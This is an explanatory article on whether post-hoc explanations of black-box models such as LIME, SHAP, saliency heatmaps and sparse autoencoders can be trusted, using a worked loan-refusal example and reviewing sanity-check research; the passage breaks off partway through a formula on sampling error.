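# The Credibility of Post-hoc Explanations of Black-Box Models

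## What a post-hoc explanation is and what would make it credible

A post-hoc explanation accounts for a machine learning model's output after the fact, using a procedure separate from the model. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to a woman who earns 24,000 euros a year and owes 9,000, and the bank tells her in a letter that low income counted most against her. The model turned her application into a refusal score, and a second program then probed the model and singled out income. Before believing the letter, she would need to know that the second program probed the same model that refused her, and that income did weigh most in that model. She would also want to know whether the program would pick income again if the bank reran it, whether the explanation is useful to her, and how she could find out if it were wrong.

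US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons in writing, and some use post-hoc methods to find them. SHAP, a method described below, is among the explanation techniques that financial firms in Britain use most, according to a survey cited in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025).

### Black boxes and models that need no second program

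A model is a black box to anyone who can observe its outputs but cannot see, or cannot follow, how it reaches them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) says this can happen because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. The bank's model can be both secret and too complicated. The applicant has no access to it, and the bank's engineers can read every parameter and still be unable to say why it refused her.

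The letter is a local explanation because it concerns one decision. A global explanation describes how the model behaves on average over many cases. In *Explaining Explainability*, a paper on credit scoring, Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) consider global explanations most useful to developers and banking supervisors. They argue that a local explanation is often the individual client's only way to judge whether her score reflects her own finances or an error. The two explanations can differ. For example, income may matter greatly across all applicants but hardly at all in her case.

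The bank could also do without the second program by using an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough that people can read its reasons directly from the model. Rudin argues for this wherever the stakes are high. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, but she reports that three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict equally well. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that a claim of inherent interpretability must itself be tested. Researchers had considered attention weights, the numbers by which some language models spread emphasis over the words of a text, inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on this. Rudin's advice also applies less widely than it did in 2018 because, as Leonelli (2026) points out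 in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. A bank working from a table of incomes and debts can still choose an interpretable model.

### Heatmaps and counterfactuals

For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap, or saliency map. A neural network's score for a class such as "husky" is a differentiable function of the pixel values, so a program can compute the gradient for each pixel, which is how fast the score would rise or fall if that pixel changed slightly, and colour the pixels where the gradient is large. Because gradients describe only tiny changes, some methods measure larger ones. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight path from a reference image, often all black, to the real image, and scales them so that the pixels' shares sum to the difference between the two images' scores. A different reference gives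 different shares. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the reference and the path among five choices that determine what the numbers mean, and conclude that every method depends on assumptions.

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this form of explanation for people affected by automated decisions. In the paper's example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them at £45,000. A program finds such explanations by searching for inputs close to the real one that receive a different output, and the recipient doesn't need to know how the model works internally. Usually several such inputs exist, and the closest is not always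 the most helpful, because some things are much harder for a person to change than others.

### LIME step by step, and SHAP on the same loan

LIME and SHAP both give each input feature a number for its part in the output. The general name for this is feature attribution, and a heatmap is a feature attribution whose features are pixels. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Their idea was that a model may be hopelessly tangled as a whole and still look nearly linear close to one particular case. LIME therefore fits a simple model g to the black box f around that case by minimising

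Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where z runs over artificial inputs, π(z) is larger for inputs near the real one, and Ω(g) penalises a complicated g. For text, LIME makes the artificial inputs by deleting words, and for images by greying out patches. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out what the standard program does with a table of numbers:

1. It cuts each feature into bands, by default four, at the quartiles of the training data.
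2. It creates artificial applicants by picking a band at random for each feature and then drawing a value inside that band.
3. It asks the black box for its output on each of them.
4. It records a 1 for every feature on which the artificial applicant shares the real applicant's band, and a 0 otherwise.
5. It gives each artificial applicant the weight exp(−k / 2ν²), where k is the number of features in a different band and ν, the kernel width, is by default 0.75 times the square root of the number of features.
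6. It fits a linear model to the ones and zeros by weighted least squares and reports the largest coefficients. The user can limit how many features the model may keep.

LIME's calculation for the loan is small enough to do by hand. If the bank's output depends only on whether income reaches 27,000 and whether debt exceeds 5,000, and LIME splits each feature into the same two bands, four artificial applicants cover every combination. With two features, 2ν² is 2.25, so an artificial applicant who differs from the real one in one band gets a weight of 0.64, and one who differs in both gets 0.41.

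| Income | Debt | Shares her income band | Shares her debt band | Model's refusal probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 27,000 | over 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| under 27,000 | 5,000 or less | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 27,000 or more | over 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 27,000 or more | 5,000 or less | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

Weighted least squares gives a constant of 0.16 and coefficients of 0.56 for her income band and 0.16 for her debt band. The linear model therefore predicts 0.88 for her, close to the black box's 0.90. If the bank allows only one feature, the linear model drops debt, the income coefficient stays at 0.56, and the prediction for her falls to 0.82. The explanation "Low income counted most against you" expresses the 0.56 coefficient in words.

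This procedure has caught real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME also has some theoretical support. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when the black box is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and that a feature the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. But they also found that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models built from decision trees, which are strong competitors on the kind of tabular data a lender holds.

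One weakness of LIME is that its explanations can depend on the kernel width. In the loan example the width hardly matters, since income's coefficient stays between 0.55 and 0.60 whatever the width. But Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* gives a single-feature example in which changing the width reverses the explanation. Molnar knows of no good way to choose the width beyond trying several and seeing whether the results make sense. The problem with this advice is that an explanation can make sense to the person choosing the width without being true.

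*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which treats a model's features as players who jointly produced its output and divides that output among them. SHAP starts from the average output over background data, a set of inputs used to represent not knowing a feature's value. With the four rows of the table as background, that average is 0.525. Learning the applicant's income first raises it by 0.275 to 0.80, and then learning her debt raises it by 0.10 to 0.90. In the other order, debt raises it by 0.075 to 0.60, and income adds 0.30. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to average each feature's contribution over the possible orders. This gives about 0.29 for income and 0.09 for debt, which together account for the full difference between 0.525 and 0.90.

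For the same applicant and model, LIME gives 0.56 for income and SHAP gives 0.29, and both calculations are correct. They differ because LIME compares her income band with the other band, while SHAP compares it with an average in which half the people already have low incomes. If a letter listed "income: 0.29" without stating the comparison, she could not tell what the figure meant.

### Five conditions for believing an explanation

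An explanation is credible when its recipient has good reason to believe it. This requires that the provider, the party that runs the model and issues both the decision and the explanation, computed the explanation in the stated way from the model used for the decision. The explanation must also be faithful to that model, stable, informative for the question asked, and checkable by the recipient. The sentence about low income could sound sensible and still fail any of these requirements.

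Whatever method produces it, an explanation can fail because it describes the wrong model. Suppose the bank retrained its model in March but the explanation program kept querying February's version. The letter would read just as well. Examiners from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found a related problem at car lenders, some of whose models used more than a thousand variables. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports that the lenders had not validated that their way of selecting the stated reasons produced accurate results, though it does not say that the reasons were false.

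Faithfulness is the condition that people most easily confuse with something else, namely plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it is true of what the model does, but it can be plausible, or convincing to people, without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to test the two separately, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge takes it for the real reasoning behind a prediction of reoffending. Rudin describes a possible example. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. A model that uses race can therefore reproduce the scores fairly well even if COMPAS never uses it, so matching a black box's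 outputs is weaker evidence of how it works than it seems. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race.

User studies also do not settle whether an explanation is true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though every explanation would be false.

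Researchers disagree about how faithful an explanation must be. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself, so Rudin concludes that every explanation is wrong somewhere, and that if one in ten is wrong, the recipient cannot trust any of them. Jacovi and Goldberg also accept that perfect faithfulness is out of reach, but they conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Rudin's objection loses most of its force for the loan applicant if someone can tell her that her explanation is one of the nine correct ones. Otherwise, an average of 90% gives her little reason to trust it.

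A stable explanation changes little when the provider reruns the method or the input changes slightly. LIME draws fresh artificial inputs on each run, so its coefficients carry some sampling error. Garreau and von Luxburg also showed that LIME's result depends on the applicant's values only through the bands they fall into. Two people whose incomes lie 50 euros either side of a quartile can therefore get entirely different explanations, even if the model gives them the same score, because the quartile is calculated from the training data and the model's output may not change there. A stable explanation can still be false, as it could be if a program blamed low income in every letter. And where the model's output changes abruptly, as the bank's does at 27,000, a good explanation should change too.

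Whether an explanation is informative depends on what the recipient wants to know. Wachter and colleagues name three purposes, which are to understand a decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change. LIME's 0.16 for debt describes the loan model accurately enough, but it might lead the applicant to spend a year paying off her debt. According to the table, that would lower her refusal probability only from 0.90 to 0.70, and a bank that refuses above 0.50 would refuse her again. The counterfactual about 3,000 more income would have been more useful to her, but it would not help if she suspected that the model used her nationality, which it does not mention. Heatmaps can be even less informative. Rudin prints two for a photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. They show which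 parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

The applicant has only her refusal letter, which doesn't give her what she needs to test the figure of 0.56. She would have to query the bank's model many times and know the bands and the kernel width. Leonelli argues that post-hoc explanations cannot support a real challenge, because anyone who disputes a LIME or SHAP score is disputing an approximation that a different system built. This argument applies to the applicant, because nobody has shown her that the approximation is good in her case. It goes too far where someone has shown this, since a fault in the approximation would then be evidence of a fault in the model. Bank examiners can demand the tests that she cannot, so a regulator may be able to check an explanation even when the person it is about cannot.

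### From the model to the world

If the letter meets all five conditions, a reader may conclude that low incomes make people default. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this does not follow, however good the model and the explanation become. Their argument concerns scientists who train a model on brain recordings or seismic data, explain it with SHAP or a heatmap, and hope to learn something about brains or earthquakes. Two checks support the inference. Reliability compares the model's predictions with what happens, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither check tests how the phenomenon produces its outcomes, so the two together cannot establish how it does.

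Their simplest illustration is a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, and heatmaps correctly showed that they relied partly on laterality markers, the labels that show left and right on the film. When the researchers swapped the markers between a healthy and an infected patient's X-rays, the networks' output shifted much more than when they swapped randomly chosen patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers indicated the source. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. Yet the heatmaps had coloured the markers just as they coloured cloudy lung tissue, and telling the two apart required knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from.

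Testing at a new hospital exposed that fault, but Oh and Jin also describe a proxy that no such test would catch. If the way patients are positioned for the image were correlated with the disease in every population anyone could collect, a model that used positioning would make the same predictions as one that used signs of disease, and more data of the same kind would never distinguish them. Someone would have to create a case that did, for example by editing signs of disease into an image without changing the patient's position, and that requires already knowing what the disease looks like.

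The gap remains even without any proxy. Two models can agree with the phenomenon on every possible input, although one goes through the same internal steps as the phenomenon and the other goes through quite different steps. Both are perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who reads the second model's explanation as an account of nature believes something false. A scientist who reads the first model's explanation that way has exactly the same evidence, and so is right only by luck.

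One reply is to build causal knowledge into the model, so that it can only work the way the phenomenon does. Oh and Jin grant that the explanation would then describe the phenomenon, but answer that the modeller assumed that structure rather than discovering it in the model. They allow a more modest use, in which an explanation suggests a hypothesis that theory or experiment can test.

The argument looks sound, but a faithful explanation of the model would still answer the applicant's first question, why the bank refused her, because the model produced the refusal. Neither she nor the bank could conclude from it that a rise in pay would make her more likely to repay the loan.

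## Image heatmaps that barely changed when the model was destroyed

By 2018 researchers had proposed many ways of drawing heatmaps for image classifiers, often guided by how good the heatmaps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the heatmaps depended on the model at all. In one example, they used a popular method called Guided Backpropagation to draw a heatmap for a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. Then they replaced every weight in the network with a random number, which destroyed its ability to estimate age, and drew the heatmap again. The two heatmaps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor judging by appearance would have had no more reason to trust the one from the working network.

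### The methods and the two tests

The team compared several methods, all of which use gradients in some way:

- The gradient heatmap uses each pixel's gradient as its score.
- Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated Gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient along the path from the reference image by the pixel's change in value along that path. If the reference is all black, that change is the pixel's own value.
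- Guided Backpropagation works out the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, a unit that outputs zero when its input is negative.
- GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, which records where in the image various patterns occur. It weights each pattern by its average gradient and adds up the locations, which gives a coarse heatmap.
- Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM heatmap by the Guided Backpropagation heatmap to get finer detail.

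The first test destroys what the network has learned, one layer at a time:

1. Draw a heatmap for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers.
3. Draw the heatmap again for the same image and compare it with the original.
4. Do the same with the next layer down, and go on until no learned weight is left.

Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in 17 stages on Inception v3, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes. They also ran it on smaller networks for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and items of clothing. The weights hold everything a network has learned, so a heatmap that stays much the same after they are destroyed can't help anyone find a fault in them.

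In the second test, the team shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. The network could do this only by memorising the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The team then compared this network's heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They argue that if a method gives the same heatmaps when diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random, it does not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

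"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared heatmaps by eye and with several similarity measures. One was rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each heatmap by score and compares the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The paper computed it once with the signs of the scores and once with absolute values, and for some methods the two results led to opposite conclusions about whether the heatmap had changed.

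### Which methods passed

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed because their heatmaps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. In the first test, their heatmaps did not change on any of the networks, no matter how many layers the team randomised. Shuffling the labels changed the Guided Backpropagation heatmaps, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit and would have seemed plausible to anyone who didn't know about the shuffling.

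For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the shape of a junco, a small bird, stayed visible in the heatmap of its photograph even after several blocks of Inception v3 were random. The rank correlation between the absolute values of the scores before and after randomization also stayed high. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, so the scores no longer matched on which pixels counted for the class and which against it. A person looking at the usual heatmap, which shows only the size of each score, would still have seen a bird.

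### Why an outline needs no trained model

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image, using no model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the heatmaps and found that some looked strikingly similar, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. In a photograph of a bird, the edges outline the bird, so a viewer can mistake the outline for the reason the network classified it as a bird.

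A calculation for a very small network shows how a heatmap can trace edges. The network slides a filter of three by three numbers over the image, passes each result through a ReLU, and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter numbers whose ReLUs are on in the pixel's immediate neighbourhood. In an evenly coloured region, neighbouring ReLUs are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and others are off, so the gradient changes. This happens with random filter numbers as well as learned ones. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that something similar holds for deeper networks. For Guided Backpropagation, they also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that the method partly reconstructs the input image under certain conditions.

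Integrated Gradients and gradient times input keep an outline for a simpler reason, which a four-pixel example can show. Suppose the pixels lie in a row across the edge of a white digit on a black background, and we take the gradients first from a trained network and then from a random one.

| Pixel value | Gradient, trained | Gradient, random | Gradient times input, trained | Gradient times input, random |
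|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.36 | −0.54 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The random network's largest gradient is on the black pixel, where multiplying by zero removes it. Ignoring signs, both networks' products are near zero on the first two pixels and large on the last two, so both heatmaps show the edge of the digit. The rank correlation between the two networks, using absolute values, is 0 for the gradients alone and 0.8 for the products. The increase comes entirely from multiplying by the image.

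Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied to an early workshop version of the experiment, which had reported a correlation of nearly 1 on MNIST. They pointed out that nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, and that with a black reference their method gives those pixels a score of exactly zero whatever the network. Shared zeros push rank correlation up, so that two lists of random positive numbers correlate at more than 0.8 once the same half of the entries in each is set to zero. The correlation on MNIST dropped to about 0.4 when they counted only the pixels that were not black, and to zero when they kept the signs of the scores. Multiplying one image by two unrelated lists of random numbers also produced a correlation of about 0.4.

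They add that they haven't shown heatmaps to be trustworthy, only that this experiment doesn't show them to be untrustworthy. Their correction to the numbers is convincing, but it does less to explain why the pictures barely changed. They accept that people look at the picture and not the numbers, and recommend drawing positive and negative scores separately.

Another remedy is to leave out the multiplication. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) tested this for Integrated Gradients on an Inception network. Without the multiplier, the heatmaps looked random from about the third randomised layer on, and their structural similarity to the originals, measured patch by patch, was about half as high. On a language model that classified film reviews, randomising the model changed the explanations with or without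 the multiplier. The model represents each word as many numbers, and the word's score is the sum of their scores. Positive and negative scores tend to cancel, so no outline of the input builds up. The failure of Integrated Gradients on photographs therefore doesn't carry over to text.

### The objection that the images decided the result

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) accept that a useful heatmap must depend on the model but doubt that the first test measured this. An MNIST image contains only a digit. The right heatmap for a trained network highlights that digit, and an untrained network may respond to it too. If so, a method that described both networks correctly would still produce similar heatmaps. The same problem may arise with ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object.

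They express the point as a formula for the effect of training on the heatmap of an image x:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(t | x).

Here S(x; M) is the heatmap for model M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is an untrained one, and the sum runs over the tasks in which the image could occur. The 2018 experiment in effect used only the natural task. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks designed so that a trained network must rely on a part of the image that an untrained network has no built-in tendency to favor.

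In the simplest experiment, a network learned to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half deleted. In another, some of the images had an added rectangle or empty circle, and one network learned to name the digit while a second learned to identify the addition. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. The experiment with photographs placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. The network trained on these pairs reached 77% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation passed in every experiment. Its heatmap for the trained network covered the espresso and left out the baboon, while its heatmap for an untrained network covered both.

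The experimenters judged these example heatmaps by eye, which had misled people before, although here they knew which object each heatmap should highlight. The examples show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but they don't make the heatmap of the child's hand any more informative. Perhaps the method ignored the weights there, or perhaps the trained and random networks both responded to the hand. Either way, the heatmap would have looked the same without any training, so the doctor can't use it to find out what the network learned from training.

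### Scoring well by adding noise

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the first test to rank methods. Its results differed from those of another check, in which they blurred the patches that a heatmap scored highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On a thousand ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) did clearly better on the blurring check than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. LRP, which several members of the team had invented, passes the output score back through the network layer by layer.

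One cause of the disagreement is noise. Structural similarity depends on how closely two heatmaps vary together, and unrelated noise does not vary together at all. A program that ignored the network and printed new random dots every time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise, which may explain part of the plain gradient's good results. It can't explain all of them, because a linear model's gradient is its list of weights and has to change when they do.

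The other cause is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network working. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, nothing above them can, and a faithful heatmap should leave that patch blank before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues prove, for example, that random weights have at most about a 3% chance of letting a group of weak signals outweigh an equal number of signals at least ten times as strong. Some networks have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer. When the team randomised single layers of such a network, its scores for the thousand classes stayed correlated with the old ones, so a faithful heatmap ought to have stayed similar too.

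This explains why a good method's heatmap may change only moderately while the lower layers are intact. It doesn't explain the hand X-ray, where Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer. Binder and colleagues don't dispute that a heatmap should respond to the weights. They want the test to be used to pass or fail methods, not to rank the ones that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test instead. In one version, they average each heatmap over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the noise. Gradient-based methods then did worse, and the largest gap in similarity between methods narrowed a little, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other version randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the heatmap becomes,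 rather than how similar it stays, because a network that has lost what it learned should produce a heatmap with little information. They compared ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and none was best on all four.

The result also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the first test to three networks that locate objects in photographs, and scored by eye how much the heatmaps changed. Guided Backpropagation scored 7 on a detector called EfficientDet-D0 and 1 on an older one, Faster R-CNN. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method becomes the plain gradient. The sample was only 15 detections, but this mechanism makes the difference easy to believe. A provider who reports that its heatmap method passed the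 test would also have to name the network.

Even on the right network, passing the test is weak evidence that a heatmap is correct. A program that reversed every sign in a gradient heatmap would report evidence for a class as evidence against it, so every heatmap would be wrong. It would still pass as easily as the original gradient, because its heatmaps would change by exactly the same amount when the weights become random. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports the first test for HiT, a newer kind of image classifier that processes a picture in patches. Randomising its layers changed the heatmaps greatly, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result does rule out a mere edge detector, but checking whether the regions are the right ones requires a case with a known answer.

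### Random baselines for methods that read a network's internals

Researchers have applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for studying language models. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list using only a few of its tens of thousands of units. Researchers hope that each unit stands for one concept, such as legal terminology. Another language model reads passages that activate a unit and describes the unit. The description scores well if it can be used to predict which other passages activate the unit.

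In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, so the scores can be high even when a model has learned nothing. In the smallest, the random versions scored relatively low, which fits Bricken and colleagues' 2023 finding that such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models. The scores fell to near chance in a control where each word received fresh random numbers every time it appeared, so they depend on some structure in the text.

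Heap and colleagues found part of the reason by counting how many different words or pieces of words activated each unit. Units in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few, which made them easy to describe. In the trained model, units in later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The usual score did not capture this difference between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models.

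Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. Each unit has a direction, the pattern of activations it adds to the rebuilt list, and the method is largely meant to learn these directions. In one baseline, the team set the directions at random and let training move them only slightly. The baseline's units scored 0.87 for their descriptions, compared with 0.90 for those of a fully trained autoencoder. When the team used single units to detect a topic or a sentiment, accuracy was 0.69 for the baseline and 0.72 for the trained autoencoder. They also tested editing, for example by altering units so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The baseline scored 0.73 on this test and the trained autoencoder 0.72.

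The team also made artificial activations from 3,200 directions it chose. Three of four autoencoder designs reproduced 71% of the variation in these data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth recovered 43% of them.

The near-equal scores are weaker evidence against the trained autoencoder than they seem, because the directions in that baseline were not wholly random. Each could change during training as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stayed at or above 0.8, which allows a learned component up to 0.6 times as long as the whole direction. The trained autoencoder did beat a version with completely frozen directions on some measures. It scored 0.72 to 0.74 on editing, against 0.57 to 0.62 for the frozen version, and in one design it accounted for 85% of the variation in the activations, against 58%. But the frozen version could match it at detecting topics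 and sentiments with single units, where both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues think that with tens of thousands of units to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by chance.

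## The shortcuts behind LIME and SHAP scores

LIME and SHAP compute their scores from a model's answers to queries, so the scores can't be as unrelated to the model as some heatmaps seemed to be. But an exact SHAP score requires more queries than most providers can run, so the software approximates it. The scores in a refusal letter may then depend on which random numbers the program drew, or on a setting that the letter doesn't mention. Some critics argue that even exact scores would mislead people.

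### The Shapley formula and its cost

For a model with d features, the SHAP score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S of the other features, including the empty one. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and background data supply the rest. The second bracket is therefore the change in that average when feature i becomes known as well.

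The features can become known in d! different orders, and the first bracket is a weight equal to the share of those orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, both weights are 1/2, and the formula gives the loan applicant 0.29 for income and 0.09 for debt, the same as averaging over the two orders did. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty subset, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

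The main argument for this formula is a theorem from game theory. It shows that only the Shapley value shares out the whole total while meeting three conditions, which Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) list in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Two players who always contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never contributes gets nothing, and each player's share in a combined game is the sum of their shares in the two original games.

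The amount of computation depends on the number of subsets, which doubles with every added feature. Twenty features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. If the program averages over 100 background rows for each subset, it needs about 105 million queries to explain one decision. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, and some of the car lenders' models that the CFPB examined had far more than thirty features.

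### Sampling subsets and background rows

The simplest shortcut is to draw some subsets at random and average feature i's contribution over them. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, describe this method, called Shapley Sampling, and note that its estimates are right on average. Each estimate still has random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

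KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the scores together. It looks for the numbers φ that minimise

Σ_S k(S) · [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ ]²,

so that the scores of the features in each subset add up as nearly as possible to that subset's effect on the average output. It requires the scores of all the features to add up exactly. The weight k(S) is (d − 1) divided by |S| · (d − |S|) times the number of subsets of that size. With 20 features, a subset containing one feature gets almost 50,000 times the weight of a subset containing ten. If KernelSHAP uses every subset, the answer is the exact Shapley value. In practice it usually uses a sample.

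The second shortcut is to use a small background set. A bank may have tens of thousands of past applicants, but many users follow the software's tutorials and take about 100 rows. Even with 100 rows, the computation is slow. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that explaining 9,000 credit decisions with 100 background rows and 1,024 subsets took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

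The third shortcut is to fill in missing features as if they were independent of the known ones. Unlike the other two, it doesn't improve with more computation, and researchers disagree about whether it is a shortcut or the correct calculation.

### How much the scores change between runs

Hwang and colleagues measured the effect of the small background set by explaining the same prediction of the same model five times, with a fresh sample of 100 rows each time. In their opening example, a model recommends with high confidence that a loan be refused to an applicant they call Alice. In one run, the top three features are credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. Another run ranks three different features at the top, namely savings, checking account status and credit history.

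Alice's case is unusual. On the German Credit data it comes from, a neural network's usual top feature ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs, and the figure was similar for a diabetes dataset. On a larger credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. That dataset has ten features, which form only 1,024 subsets. KernelSHAP could use all of them, so the differences must have come from the background rows.

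The usual way to compare two explanations, which is to measure the distance between their lists of scores, would have missed this. Hwang and colleagues found that the distance almost never exceeded what they would expect from random scores of a similar size. The order changed because several features had nearly equal scores, so a small error was enough to swap them. A letter that gives one main reason can therefore name a different reason even when every score has barely changed.

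A larger background set makes the order of features more stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that with 50 background rows, sampling noise made the order unstable for 11% of the 435 pairs of features in one experiment. With 200 rows the share fell to 4%, but the computation took four times as much work. When the comparison was between 20 neural networks instead of repeated explanations of one, the order was unstable for 87% of pairs. The bank could therefore retrain its model and give the same applicant a different main reason, though this doesn't make the explanation of any one network false.

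A provider can measure how unstable its scores are with only a few reruns. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) measures how well the scores of different features stay separated across runs. For LIME and SHAP, the result depended little on the number of runs, though on one dataset five runs overstated the separation.

### Error bars and what they leave out

Goldwasser and Hooker test whether the top feature would still rank first with unlimited samples. They ran the test on neural networks for five datasets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. It rarely certified a wrong order, keeping its error rate within the limit they had set. But at the 5% level, it failed to certify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the German Credit inputs. The top feature may still have been right in those cases, since a failed test shows only that there were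 too few samples to be sure.

They also offer methods that keep sampling until the order is certain enough. For two features with estimated scores φᵢ and φⱼ, the number of samples needed for each is roughly

n = ( z / (φᵢ − φⱼ) )² · (σᵢ² + σⱼ²),

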